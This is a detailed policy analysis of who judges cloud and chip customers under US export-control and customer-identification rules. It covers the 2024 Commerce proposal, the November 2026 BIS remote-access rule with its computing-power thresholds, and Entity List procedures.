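The liability standard can make a provider less likely to refuse too many customers. Under strict liability, a provider pays for any bad customer, however carefully it checked. If it pays only when it was careless, a provider that investigates properly expects no penalty and can accept everyone who passes. But if carelessness is judged only by what the provider actually knew, it has a reason not to ask. The presumption of knowledge in BIS's November rule is meant to prevent this.

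A safe harbor goes further and lists the checks that protect a company from punishment. Chip foundries have something close to one. After companies asked for clearer procedures, the Bureau of Industry and Security set them out in *Implementation of additional due diligence measures for advanced computing integrated circuits* (2025). A foundry must presume that an advanced chip needs a license, but it can overcome the presumption in specified ways, for example if an approved packaging company confirms that the chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors. A cloud customer's intentions are harder to verify than a transistor count. A safe harbor also gives a company little reason to look further once it has completed the listed checks. By Nvidia's account, for example, Megaspeed would have passed a check for Chinese shareholders.

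Providers can also take the decision away from the people who profit from the sale. Nvidia said in November 2026 that it had recently formed a committee to oversee export compliance. A compliance officer who can refuse customers and has no share in the revenue is less likely to approve a lucrative customer without proper scrutiny. But, much like a government official, the officer isn't blamed for turning away harmless customers, so someone would have to review refusals as well as approvals.

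The regulators who punished TD Bank put pressure directly on its sales side by capping the total assets of its American retail banks at $434 billion. The executives who had kept the compliance budget flat could not expand the business until they had repaired the controls.

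## Who judges what under the 2024 proposed US identification rule

Under the Commerce Department's proposal of 29 January 2024, providers would have identified customers and the Secretary of Commerce would have decided whom to exclude. In most cases, nobody would have been required to judge a customer whose identity documents were in order but whose behavior looked suspicious.

The proposal combined two presidential orders with different aims. The White House's *Executive Order 13984* (2021), which President Trump signed, told Commerce to make providers verify foreign customers and let the Secretary restrict those involved in hacking. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, added the AI training reports and told Commerce to make foreign resellers verify their own customers. Both orders relied on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), which lets a president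 regulate dealings with foreigners during a declared emergency. According to the White House's *Letters to the Speaker of the House and President of the Senate* (2023), Biden's order relied on an emergency over foreign hacking declared in 2015. This probably explains why the AI reports cover only models that could help with cyberattacks.

### Establishing who the customer is

The rule would apply to any American company that rents out cloud infrastructure, including resellers but not foreign subsidiaries. The Bureau of Industry and Security estimated that it would cover between 25 and 1,837 companies. The higher figure includes every telecommunications reseller in the country, most of which probably don't resell cloud services.

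Each company writes its own customer identification program to suit its size, products and customers. Commerce does not approve the program in advance, though it asked the public whether it should. A reseller can adopt its supplier's program instead of writing one.

The provider first has to decide whether a customer is American. If the customer and all its beneficial owners are, nothing else in the rule applies. The proposal uses FinCEN's definition of a beneficial owner, with an ownership threshold of 25 percent. A Texas start-up with American owners would be exempt from the rest of the rule, but if a Brazilian investor owned 30 percent of it, the provider would have to verify her identity.

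Several commenters objected that a provider can find out who is foreign only by checking everyone. The Center for Democracy & Technology (2024), a privacy group, pointed out that an American driver's license does not prove its holder is a citizen or permanent resident, because foreign visitors can get one too. Providers would end up asking Americans for passports and keeping copies in case of an audit. The proposed definition of an American was wider than the group implied, since it included anyone located in the United States. However, a customer's location is no easier to prove online.

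Commerce decides the minimum that a provider must collect from foreign customers and owners:

- name and address, including the places from which the customer will use the service
- means and source of payment
- email address and telephone number
- the internet addresses that the customer uses to reach the account, with the date and time of each visit

Providers may ask customers for more information than the proposed rule requires. Commerce left national identity numbers out of the requirements after commenters in the first consultation persuaded it that checking them would be too burdensome. BSA (2024), a trade association whose members include Microsoft, IBM and Oracle, wanted Commerce to drop the place of use as well, because one business customer may log in from dozens of places at once.

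The provider decides how to verify this information and can use documents, other methods or both, but it must reach a "reasonable belief that it knows the true identity of each customer". The proposal calls the procedures "risk-based", which refers to how much effort the provider puts into confirming an identity, not to how dangerous it thinks the customer is. That effort depends on the kind of service, the way customers open accounts and the information available. A provider might accept a payment card and a working telephone number for a small web server, but require company documents from a customer who wants a thousand chips.

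The Internet Infrastructure Coalition (2024), which mostly represents small and medium-sized companies, complained that this left providers guessing. It predicted that wealthier companies would collect more information than necessary to be safe, while smaller ones would face constant legal uncertainty. It therefore asked the government to list steps that would protect a provider from punishment. The request fits awkwardly with the industry's wish for flexibility, but it makes sense for a company without a compliance department.

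The provider also decides when to refuse or close an account. Its program must state when it will not open an account, what a customer may do while checks continue, when it will close an account after the checks fail, and what help it offers to people it has wrongly failed to identify. The proposed rule is unclear about whether customers may use an account before they are verified. It requires providers to verify customers before opening an account, but also to set terms for using an account during verification. BSA wanted the final rule to allow such use, because customers who had to wait might go to a foreign competitor.

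All these refusals depend on identity. A provider may have to turn away a customer whose identity it cannot establish, but the identification program does not require it to refuse a verified customer whose conduct is suspicious. Likewise, a provider can be penalized for failing to run its program, but not for accepting a hacker who passed its identity checks.

This would reduce the pressure to reject anyone who might turn out to be dangerous, but not the pressure to reject small foreign customers with poor documents. The maximum civil penalty is the greater of $250,000, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction. A hobbyist who rents a server for $20 a month brings in $240 a year, so the maximum penalty for mishandling the account is more than a thousand times its annual revenue. Willful violations can also lead to a fine of $1 million and 20 years in prison, which BSA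 called disproportionate.

### Judging resellers

The proposed rule would require American providers to judge the risk posed by foreign resellers. A provider would have to make sure that each reseller has its own identification program. If it has evidence that a reseller is not making a good-faith effort to prevent hacking, it would have to start closing the account and report any malicious activity to the authorities. It would have to end the relationship within 30 days if it knows that the reseller has not fixed the problem, or if keeping the reseller would otherwise increase the risk of malicious use.

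BSA asked Commerce to remove the good-faith test, arguing that providers cannot see into a reseller's systems. The objection has some merit, since a provider may receive complaints about attacks from a reseller's servers but cannot observe how carefully the reseller checks passports. The provider would probably have to judge good faith by the number of complaints and how quickly the reseller responds, which may depend as much on the reseller's size as on its intentions.

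### What Commerce receives

The proposal sends Commerce a lot of information about providers and very little about most of their customers.

| Information | Where it goes |
|---|---|
| Names, contact and payment details, and internet addresses of foreign customers and owners | Stays with the provider for at least two years after the account closes or the customer last uses it |
| Methods of verifying customers and of detecting abuse and large AI training runs | To Commerce every year |
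| Number of customers, and a description of the customer base abroad | To Commerce every year |
| Number of unverified foreign accounts, with opening dates and planned action | To Commerce every year |
| List of foreign resellers, with a certification form for each | To Commerce every year |
| The full written program | To Commerce within ten days of a request |
| Identity of a foreign customer training a reportable AI model, with details of the training | To Commerce within 15 days |

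The yearly certification would help officials judge whether a provider's checks are adequate, but not whether an ordinary customer is a risk, because it does not contain the customer's name. Police who wanted the name would have to request it from the provider through the usual legal process. The department said the two-year retention period was meant to ensure that the records still existed when police asked for them. BSA proposed 90 days, and the Center for Democracy & Technology warned that a store of such records would attract the hackers the rule was supposed to stop.

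BSA also doubted that officials would learn anything useful from the certifications. It argued that attacks are carried out by specific people, and that a description of a provider's customers in Indonesia, for example, would not help find them. It wanted providers to report to Commerce only when their programs changed significantly, which would also spare the department from hiring staff to read hundreds of nearly identical forms.

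Commerce makes the final decision on whether a program is adequate. It can inspect a program, list its shortcomings and set a deadline for correcting them. It also decides, at its "sole discretion", which providers are risky enough to assess, and can ask for an audit. After an assessment, it recommends improvements. If a provider ignores a recommendation, Commerce treats that as a sign of risk, which can lead to further assessments.

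### Reports on AI training

The proposal's rules on AI training come closest to sending raw data to an agency. A provider must report any transaction in which it knows that a foreign customer is training, or could train, a large AI model with capabilities useful for hacking. "Knowledge" has the same meaning as in export law. Foreign resellers report to their American supplier, which passes the report on to Commerce.

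The report identifies the customer and gives the estimated number of operations, the expected start and finish dates, and the type of chip. It also covers how the customer protects its finished model and any serious security breaches in the past four years. Commerce can then ask for more information if it sees a national security concern, and the provider has 15 days to answer.

Commerce would decide which models are reportable by publishing technical conditions in the Federal Register, possibly including a compute threshold, and could update them as the technology changed. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition argued that because these conditions would bind providers, Commerce could not lawfully set them without consulting the public each time. Frequent consultation would slow updates in a field where the largest training runs grow every year, but without it Commerce could suddenly and greatly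 enlarge the set of reportable customers.

Providers must then apply the conditions to actual customers, sometimes before training starts. In one example in the proposal, an American company invests in a foreign one and pays partly in credits for its own cloud service. The American company must file a report if it has reason to believe that the foreign company will use the credits to train a reportable model. In another example, an American company agrees to train a harmless model for a foreign client. Its duty to report begins when changes made during training give it reason to believe that the model will meet the conditions.

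Providers could apply a clear compute threshold fairly easily, because they can estimate operations from their billing records. The proposed definition went beyond compute and covered models that could help with social engineering (tricking people into giving up secrets or access) and with spreading disinformation. The Center for Democracy & Technology doubted that any large model would fall outside it. Wilson Sonsini's *First Proposed Rules Under Biden AI Order* warned that if Commerce defined the models broadly, it might receive reports on nearly every foreign party training one. BSA preferred a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, but acknowledged that this would miss powerful smaller models and catch some customers using the computing power for something else.

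BSA also said that providers do not have much of the information in the report. For example, they generally cannot tell whether someone has stolen a customer's model. BSA suggested that foreign customers report their own training to the US government and that providers only check that they have. Allison and Triolo proposed a similarly minor role for cloud companies, and BSA's suggestion has the same weakness, although providers could at least compare the declared number of operations with their own records.

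The proposal includes almost nothing about what Commerce should do with a report. It sets no test for deciding whether a training run is acceptable, and a customer can continue training after the provider has reported it. Officials would need authority from outside the proposal to stop a run.

### Suspicious behavior and the exemption

The proposal's red flags cover only signs of possible hacking. Commerce asked commenters whether providers should have to report red flags to it or to another agency, but apart from its rule on resellers, the draft would not require a provider to tell anyone if it noticed something odd about a customer.

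A provider can ask the Secretary for an exemption from the identification program if it runs an "Abuse of IaaS Products Deterrence Program" to look for signs of abuse and respond to them. It has to choose the relevant red flags, such as inconsistent identity documents or unusual account activity, and detect them. It then decides whether to watch the account, contact the customer, close the account, notify the police or do nothing. Providers without an exemption mainly have to establish who their customers are rather than judge how they behave.

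The Secretary decides whether to grant the exemption after consulting the Defense Secretary, the Attorney General, the Homeland Security Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence. The decision depends partly on how well the provider detects red flags and supervises its resellers. It also depends on whether the provider voluntarily gives police technical evidence about attacks, and whether it joins a group of providers that shares data while protecting privacy. Exempt providers still have to report foreign AI training.

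Many commenters preferred the exemption to the rule itself. In a joint letter, the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA, 2024) and ten other groups asked Commerce to emphasize abuse prevention over identity checks. They listed measures their members already took, including checking customers when they open accounts and analyzing their behavior. Their main objection was to how the Secretary would decide on exemptions. *Comments of the Computer & Communications Industry Association* (2024) noted that the proposal set no deadline for a decision and let the Secretary revoke an exemption at any time, without notice or appeal. CCIA expected many companies to choose an identification program they considered useless because, unlike an exemption, they could rely on it.

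BSA suggested a deadline, written reasons for refusal, a right of appeal and a temporary exemption while the Secretary considered the request. It preferred to let providers qualify automatically by meeting an existing security standard. The Institute for Security and Technology's *IST Submits Comments on the Bureau of Industry and Security's Proposed Regulation* (2024) similarly asked for minimum requirements and a fair procedure before revocation. Automatic exemption would be more predictable, but a security certificate mostly shows that a company has sound procedures, not how often it catches hackers among its customers.

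### Special measures against countries and people

Under the proposal, the Secretary of Commerce decides whether to exclude foreigners for hacking, and can use two "special measures" to do so. The first lets the Secretary prohibit American providers from opening or keeping accounts for people located in a particular country, or set conditions on those accounts. The second applies the same restrictions to a particular foreign person or company. Since 2001, the Treasury has had a similar power over foreign banks suspected of money laundering.

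The Secretary can open an investigation independently or after a referral from another agency or a provider. To act against a country, the Secretary must find reasonable grounds to conclude that a "significant number" of foreigners there use American infrastructure for hacking or sell it to hackers. The Secretary must also consider how much hacking comes from the country and whether it has a treaty with the United States on sharing evidence. To act against a single person or company, the Secretary must find reasonable grounds to conclude that there is a pattern of such conduct, and must consider how much of the use is legitimate and whether a milder step would be enough.

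Before choosing a measure, the Secretary consults six other senior officials, including the Secretaries of State and the Treasury, and weighs the harm to American providers and to legitimate business. The decision must include a written, unclassified summary. Two congressional committees must be notified within ten days, and the measure expires after a year unless the Secretary extends it.

These steps would let the government use its own intelligence but would also make the measures slow. The explanatory notice says a decision takes effect 30 days after publication, but the rule text says providers do not have to act for 180 days. A hacker could be gone long before then. The measures might work better against a reseller that depends on its contract with an American provider, or a company that keeps coming back under its own name.

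In a measure against a country, the Secretary would be judging a place, so the measure could exclude both a hospital and a hacker in the same city, although the Secretary could set conditions instead of a complete ban. BSA wanted the Secretary to try diplomacy first and to consider whether excluded customers would move to foreign providers, where American investigators would have more trouble tracing them.

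Neither measure would reach a Chinese company that rents advanced chips to train a model without attacking anyone, because the Secretary needs evidence of malicious cyber activity to impose them. The proposal defines such activity as attempts to compromise computers, networks or the information on them. Under the identification program, the provider would at least record who owned the company, but it would not have to refuse its business. Commerce would not normally learn the company's name unless the model was reportable.

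### What the commenters wanted

Unlike most commenters in 2021, the main trade associations opposed identity checks in 2024. They relied heavily on a 2023 report by the National Security Telecommunications Advisory Committee, a panel of industry executives that advises the president. The report concluded that verifying foreign customers was unlikely to reduce abuse of American infrastructure and might cause friction with allies. The panel's members knew the subject well, but some worked for companies that would have to carry out the checks.

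CCIA expected the checks to fail because hackers can use stolen identities, and stricter checks would increase the market for them. Hackers can also avoid renting servers, as the Chinese group Volt Typhoon did when it took over poorly protected routers and other devices. CCIA added that money spent on checking documents would be unavailable for security, and that some providers might stop offering free protection to small organizations. ITIF, a technology think tank, shared the government's goal in its *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024) but also expected the measures to be ineffective.

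The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024), which also signed the joint letter, acknowledged that the program was partly meant to help the police obtain information. The program can serve that purpose without preventing hackers from opening accounts, because even a customer who gives a false name leaves a payment record and an internet address that investigators can compare with other cases. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition replied that the Commerce Department had produced no reliable data on how often hackers used rented servers or how much harm an identification program would prevent. It wanted the proposal withdrawn.

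Privacy groups were more concerned with how data would pass between providers and officials than with which of them would judge customers better. The Center for Democracy & Technology accepted that providers could lawfully collect the records, but wanted them to keep less information for a shorter time. It objected to automatic reports to Commerce on AI customers, which it said would violate the Stored Communications Act, a law protecting customer records. It argued that officials should have to obtain a subpoena, court order or warrant for the particular customer. The Consumer Choice Center (2024) focused on the risk that the stored data would leak.

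BSA was more open to a government role in AI than in hacking. It thought customer checks could help officials learn about the most capable models if the rule was narrow, and it wanted a separate rule for AI. But none of BSA, CCIA and the Center for Democracy & Technology proposed that an agency judge ordinary customers. The trade associations wanted providers to judge them through their own abuse prevention, and the Center wanted the government to seek records case by case.

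### Status in December 2026

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025, the first day of his second term. This removed the instruction to require AI training reports and the main basis for the duties on foreign resellers. Executive Order 13984, which he had signed in his first term, appears to remain in force. The White House's *Message to the Congress on Strengthening and Promoting Innovation* (2025), sent four days before Trump returned to office, still listed it among the orders on the national emergency over hacking.

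The identification program and the special measures could therefore survive without the AI reports. The proposed rule's list of legal authorities cites the 2021 order but not the 2023 one. CCIA maintains that even this part of the rule would exceed the president's emergency powers, because providers would have to check Americans to find the foreigners, and IEEPA does not cover purely domestic transactions. Commerce could answer that it regulates only foreign accounts and that checking Americans is a step toward finding those accounts. No court has settled the question, because there is no final rule to challenge.

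The proposal is probably dormant, more than two and a half years after the comment period closed, but it is unclear whether Commerce has formally withdrawn it. If the department did issue a final rule, providers would still have time to prepare, because it expected to require compliance within a year of publication.

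## Who judges what under the November 2026 US remote-access rule

Another rule already requires companies to judge cloud customers, although the 2024 proposal is dormant. The Bureau of Industry and Security issued its rule on rented chips as an interim final rule, which binds companies immediately and lets the public comment afterwards. The rule covers Chinese companies that rent advanced chips without attacking anyone, which the 2024 proposal would have left alone. Officials decide only the cases that chip sellers and data centers bring to them.

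### What triggers the license requirement

The rule regulates the movement of chips and treats renting as one of their uses. A supplier needs a license to ship advanced chips to a foreign data center, or to hand them over within a foreign country, if it knows that the data center gives or will give restricted-country companies access to more than 12 million TPP. Besides China and Macau, the headquarters test covers Russia, Iran and about twenty other countries under a US arms embargo.

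A chip's total processing performance (TPP) is its peak number of operations a second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An Nvidia H100 can perform 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, which gives 15,832. Aggregate TPP is the sum for all the chips in a group. The National Law Review article converted the threshold into hardware:

| Hardware | Approximate TPP per unit | Units needed to pass 12 million |
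|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |
| Rack of 72 Nvidia B200s | 2,592,000 | 5 |

TPP measures computing speed, so the threshold depends on how many chips restricted-country companies can use, not how long they use them. The law firms that have summarized the rule mention no minimum rental period. If there is none, renting out 800 H100s for a weekend would cross the threshold, but renting out 700 for three years would not.

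The threshold is low compared with what a frontier model needs. At 40 percent utilization, 758 H100s would take more than a year to reach the EU threshold of 10²⁵ operations. But BIS also wants to limit the running of advanced models, and a cluster of this size can run or adapt many finished models.

The rule adds together the computing power of "linked data centers," which are sites that share resources and workloads over a network as if they were one. A digital connection is enough to link them. Cloud companies commonly connect their sites, so each operator has to judge which of its sites work together closely enough to count. Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to consider separating the computing power that serves restricted-country customers from the rest.

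### The data center checks and the seller collects proof

The data center makes the first judgment, because it has the contracts with the people who rent the chips. The seller must obtain "sufficient information" about the data center's ownership checks. If the seller gets none, the presumption of knowledge applies, and the seller must resolve the doubt, apply for a license or give up the sale.

The seller decides whether the information is sufficient and bears the risk that BIS will later disagree. The presumption covers a data center that gives no answer. It is less useful against one that gives a false or vague answer, because BIS would then have to show that the seller was aware of a high probability of forbidden use. A seller with a large order at stake therefore has a reason to accept limited information, though not a complete lack of it.

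Ownership checks go further than the headquarters test, which misses a Singapore company owned by an individual in Shanghai. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) describes the license requirement as covering customers owned or controlled by individuals in restricted countries, which would include this company. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reads the note on customer checks as defining "ultimate parent" broadly, to include control as well as ownership. Most other law firms describe only the headquarters test. BIS says it asks about ownership to stop companies from avoiding the rule through restructurings and spinoffs, which suggests that sellers should at least treat the Shanghai owner as a red flag.

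According to the explanatory text, the rule also covers a customer outside the restricted countries that uses the rented chips to train AI models for a restricted-country company, takes part in such training, or provides models to such a company. The last case is so broad that it would seem to include a French developer that trains a model in a German data center and then sells access to a Chinese manufacturer. The data center has no routine way to learn who buys its customer's product.

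The seller's duty mostly ends with the sale, because it is judged on what it knew at the time. If it ships without a license, it must tell the buyer in writing that a later change to forbidden use would require a license. BIS treats such a change as a transfer of the chips, even if they stay in the same rack under the same owner. The data center must then apply for its own license, whether or not it took part in the original import. WilmerHale notes that an American company running a data center abroad has the same duty.

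### Which decisions reach BIS

BIS reviews license applications case by case to decide whether a service may go ahead. It can also notify a company that a particular shipment needs a license, without waiting for the company to reach that conclusion.

Case-by-case review is more lenient, at least on paper, than the policy on selling the best chips outright. Direct sales to companies from restricted countries still mostly face a presumption of denial, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). On paper, a Chinese company that wants 1,000 B200s would therefore have a better chance of renting them in Germany than of buying them. The difference may disappear in practice, since BIS could still refuse every application under case-by-case review.

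For five countries, BIS judges the sale itself. Since November, suppliers have needed a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the data center's customers are. Katten reports that BIS will consider the country's own export controls and its cooperation with the United States. Suppliers don't need a license if the recipient or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in the United States, but they must then send BIS monthly reports. BIS therefore reviews new sales of advanced chips to a Malaysian-owned data center in Malaysia, but for a German-owned data center in Germany, the seller first decides whether BIS needs to review the sale.

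The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) made customer checks a license condition in January 2026 for chips going to China itself. According to Pillsbury, the policy applies to chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. These limits admit Nvidia's H200 but not its B200. According to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*, the exporter must also show that the total TPP it sends will not exceed half of what has gone to American customers for use in the United States. It must also describe to BIS how the Chinese recipient checks its own customers to prevent remote access by military and weapons users.

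The exporter of an H200 must also give BIS a list of the intended remote users in China and several other countries, so BIS can compare the names with its own intelligence before it decides. Under the November rule, the seller collects information about the data center's checks, and BIS normally sees it only if someone applies for a license or BIS asks. The H200 conditions are closer to having an agency judge customers, although the Chinese recipient still supplies the names and has little reason to list a user that BIS would reject.

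The November rule also formally ended the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which would have divided countries into tiers and let BIS approve data center operators in advance. The Diffusion Rule would have allowed each customer 26.9 million TPP a year without a license, more than twice the new threshold, though it counted chips shipped and not access to them. BIS announced in May 2025 that it was withdrawing the rule, two days before it was to take effect, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. Miller & Chevalier (2026) noted that BIS had still not formally rescinded it in the middle of 2026. Under the Diffusion Rule, officials would have made more of the judgments in advance, about countries and operators, while the November rule leaves more of the judgments to sellers and data centers, which have to assess individual customers.

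### Three customers with Chinese parents

Suppose a Malaysian data center rents Nvidia B200s to three customers, each with a parent company in China. Two of them rent 100 chips each, or 3.6 million TPP, and the third rents 150, or 5.4 million. None comes near the threshold alone, but together they rent 12.6 million TPP.

Whether the data center needs a license depends on whether it has to add the three together, and BIS has not made this clear. BIS's summary of the rule refers to data centers that supply "companies" headquartered in restricted countries, but the background section refers to access for "an entity". The definition of aggregate TPP does not help, because it covers how to add up chips but not customers.

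Law firms disagree about whose access counts toward the threshold. WilmerHale reads the rule as counting the access of all restricted-country companies at a data center, which would put the Malaysian data center over the threshold. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer thinks the text is unclear on this point. Katten describes the threshold as applying to a single company and advises operators to track computing power for each customer group. If the count is by corporate group, the Malaysian data center needs a license only if all three customers have the same ultimate parent, because any two of them together have at most 9 million TPP.

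WilmerHale's reading fits the wording better, since most accounts of the section creating the requirement use the plural. It is also harder to evade. If each company had its own allowance, an operator could rent 333 B200s to each of twenty Chinese customers, or 6,660 chips in all, without crossing the threshold. The argument for counting separately is that three unrelated companies with small clusters cannot train a large model together, and stopping such training is one of the rule's main purposes. But a data center might struggle to tell three unrelated companies from three fronts for a single company.

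Until BIS clarifies the matter, a cautious operator will add the three customers' TPP together. The first two have only 9 million TPP between them, so the third takes the total past 12 million. If the chips are already in the data center, renting them to the third customer changes their use, and the operator must apply for the license itself. It could instead rent out 17 fewer chips, because 333 B200s come to just under 12 million TPP. Refusing the third customer would also work, though that customer may be no riskier than the other two.

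If the data center wants to grow, it cannot avoid BIS questions about who its customers are for long. A Malaysian-owned operator needs a license for any new advanced chips, and officials reviewing the application can ask who uses the chips it already has.

### Services that began before the rule

A data center that already provided a "significant volume" of computing power to restricted-country companies must obtain a license within 90 days to continue doing so. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer puts the deadline at 17 February 2027 and stresses that applying by then is not enough. An operator that applies before the deadline could therefore still miss it if BIS is slow to decide.

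BIS did not define "significant volume" for this purpose, although WilmerHale thinks it probably means the 12 million threshold. Unusually, BIS warns that the consequence of continuing without a license is "future export restrictions", not a fine. This may be because a data center with the same customers and chips as before has not changed how the chips are used, so there may be no new transfer for BIS to license, though BIS can still refuse to let it have more chips.

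Some of these data centers may already have broken a separate, older requirement, which applies when a Chinese company uses more than half of a data center. BIS traces that requirement to a 2023 rule on chips shipped "for an entity" headquartered in a restricted country, and urges companies that broke it to report themselves. The National Law Review article mocks this reading as a retroactive prohibition, and Morrison Foerster calls BIS's statements about past arrangements "contestable". BIS had given some warning in May 2026, when it issued guidance that the 2023 requirement remained in force for restricted-country companies with operations elsewhere. But Greenberg Traurig (2026) describes that guidance as concerning companies that receive the chips, which is different from renting time on someone else's chips.

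The old test depends on the share of a data center's computing power that Chinese companies use, and the new one on the total amount they use, so a data center can pass one and fail the other. If Chinese companies use 4,000 of a data center's 10,000 H100s, their share is 40 percent, but those chips have about 63 million TPP, more than five times the new threshold. If they use 240 of 400, those chips have less than 4 million TPP but make up 60 percent of the total. Under BIS's reading, the exporter to the second data center may have needed a license since 2023. Its operator takes a risk by applying for a license now, because the application could reveal a past violation by its supplier. Katten advises companies to consult a lawyer before reporting themselves.

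### Recommender systems

The license requirement does not apply to computing power used only for commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or videos that a shop or social media company shows its users. BIS considers these systems less dangerous than other AI. To qualify, a system must be "exclusively designed and exclusively used" for ranking, filtering or suggesting things, and it must not generate new content. A social media company that used the same chips to write advertisements would lose the exclusion.

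Data centers would struggle to tell whether a customer is running a recommender system or a chatbot without looking at its code, because the billing records are the same for both. A classifier that detects training would not distinguish them either, because developers have to train recommender systems too. Data centers will probably rely on the customer's word and look for obvious inconsistencies, such as a small shop renting 5,000 chips.

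The supplier must report the arrangement to BIS, including the customer, the amount of computing power and the checks carried out. The supplier thus vouches for the workload of a company it may not know. Katten also noticed that BIS's explanatory text gives operators serving recommender systems 90 days before they need a license, which conflicts with excluding them altogether. Katten recommends confirming that the exclusion is available before relying on it.

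### Chips in the United States and the dispute over authority

The rule does not cover chips inside the United States, because there is no export to license, and BIS refers throughout to foreign data centers. A Chinese company could therefore rent 5,000 B200s in Virginia without triggering the rule, but renting 400 in Malaysia would trigger it. The 2024 proposal would not have required the Virginia provider to refuse the customer either.

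BIS's power to regulate computing rentals, even abroad, is in dispute, partly because BIS has advised that selling computing capacity falls outside the export rules. It took this position in 2009 and repeated it in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, which thinks the new rule narrows that position without abandoning it. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* explains that, under the 2009 opinion, a cloud provider is not the exporter of technology that a customer creates on the provider's machines and downloads.

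BIS avoids a direct contradiction by attaching the license to the chips. Its case is strongest when a seller ships new hardware knowing what the buyer will do with it, since export rules already restrict shipments for particular uses. The case is weaker when a data center operator has owned its chips for two years and signs a new customer. BIS calls this a transfer, although only the customer's data has moved.

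Congress could have removed the doubt by passing the Remote Access Security Act, which would have extended export controls to remote access through cloud services. WilmerHale points out that BIS had argued for the bill, apparently believing it needed new authority. The bill had some bipartisan support and went from the House to the Senate, but it had not become law when BIS issued the rule. A company challenging the rule could cite BIS's support for the bill as evidence that BIS once doubted its own power. BIS could answer that the bill would have covered much more, including computing power rented from data centers in the United States.

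### First reactions

The public can comment until 19 January 2027, so most reactions in December 2026 come from law firms advising companies that have to comply. They agree that the checks will be burdensome. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer expects that companies will need a reliable way to measure computing power across all their customers, and Morrison Foerster lists the threshold and the method of adding up computing power as points worth raising with BIS. These firms' clients are sellers and operators, so they are more likely to write about the burden than about how many Chinese companies will lose access.

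Foreign governments also have to decide how much to help. Shortly before the rule appeared, Malaysia's trade minister said that data centers there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA. Malaysian officials could then check whether an operator owns more chips than it admits, but not who rents them. The Commerce Department has said that it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion, and that it could respond with import restrictions or stricter licensing for the whole country.

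## Judgments the government makes itself: the Entity List and "is informed" letters

The remote-access rule leaves the first judgment of risk to sellers and data centers, but officials can also make that judgment themselves by naming a company. They can do this publicly by adding the company to the Entity List, or privately by sending an "is informed" letter, which tells one seller that a particular transaction now needs a license. Businesses then only have to recognize the customer and comply.

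### How a company gets onto the Entity List

The End-User Review Committee decides who goes on the Entity List. Its members come from the Departments of Commerce, State, Defense and Energy, and sometimes the Treasury, and Commerce chairs it. BIS's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 744* lets the committee add a company by majority vote but requires a unanimous vote to remove one or change its entry, so a single department can keep a company on the list. Any member may propose a change at any time, and the committee reviews the whole list once a year, according to BIS. A department that loses a vote can appeal to higher interagency bodies and finally to the president.

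Under the export regulations, listing a company requires "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts" that it has acted against US national security or foreign policy interests, or poses a significant risk of doing so. A criminal conviction takes far more proof. The standard also lets the committee act on what a company might do, so BIS could list Megaspeed for a "significant risk" of diversion while the Justice Department was still investigating whether it had committed a crime.

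Committee members can rely on classified intelligence. BIS publishes the company's name, its known addresses and a short reason, but it does not have to publish the evidence. An exporter therefore learns whom to refuse, but not how strong the case was or which facts led to the listing, and those facts might have helped it recognize similar companies. Export control law also exempts BIS from publishing a proposal and taking comments first, which could give the company time to stockpile.

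A committee vote has no effect on exporters until Commerce publishes the decision. According to *US holds off blacklisting China's DeepSeek, more than 100 firms* (Reuters, in The Straits Times, 2026), the committee approved listings in 2025 for DeepSeek, the memory-chip maker CXMT and other Chinese companies, but Commerce had not published them as of June 2026. One of the unnamed sources counted at least 75 approved companies in chipmaking and AI. Several sources said the official in charge of BIS wanted to avoid escalating tensions with China. If they are right, Commerce could hold up the listings by not publishing them, without winning a vote or appealing to the president.

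The delay probably matters least for DeepSeek, since compliance departments already know of it. One source thought it was more important to list obscure companies, such as several that supplied Russian drones later recovered in Poland, because American suppliers may not know what those companies do. A supplier that searched for one of them in early 2026 would have found nothing, even though officials had already decided it was dangerous.

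Listings can also come late because investigations are slow. Commerce inspected Megaspeed with Singaporean officials in June 2025, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*, but BIS did not list the company until November 2026. Once BIS acts, a listing can take effect immediately. Megaspeed's took effect when the government put the notice on display, before formal publication, according to Qazinform's *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed* (2026).

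### Matching names

Providers mostly do clerical name screening, though an employee has to decide whether near matches, such as a Chinese name with two English spellings, refer to the same company. BIS usually presumes it will deny a license for a listed company, so most sellers refuse the business instead of applying. Every seller uses the same list, so a listed company cannot look for a more lenient seller, and the size of its purchase doesn't change the answer.

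The Entity List restricts exports of goods, software and technology, and BIS has advised that selling computing capacity is not an export. A provider may therefore be free to rent servers in Virginia to a company that is only on the Entity List, as long as it does not also send the company controlled software or technology. The Treasury's sanctions list is stricter. It generally bars Americans from providing services as well, so an American provider must refuse a customer on that list.

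Other rules can still restrict cloud services. Americans need a license to knowingly support weapons of mass destruction programs or certain foreign military-intelligence agencies, even if they provide only a service. The remote-access rule also limits what foreign data centers can offer to companies with Chinese parents, whether or not BIS has listed them. A cautious provider will probably refuse a listed customer anyway, since the listing is a red flag and ignoring it would be hard to justify later.

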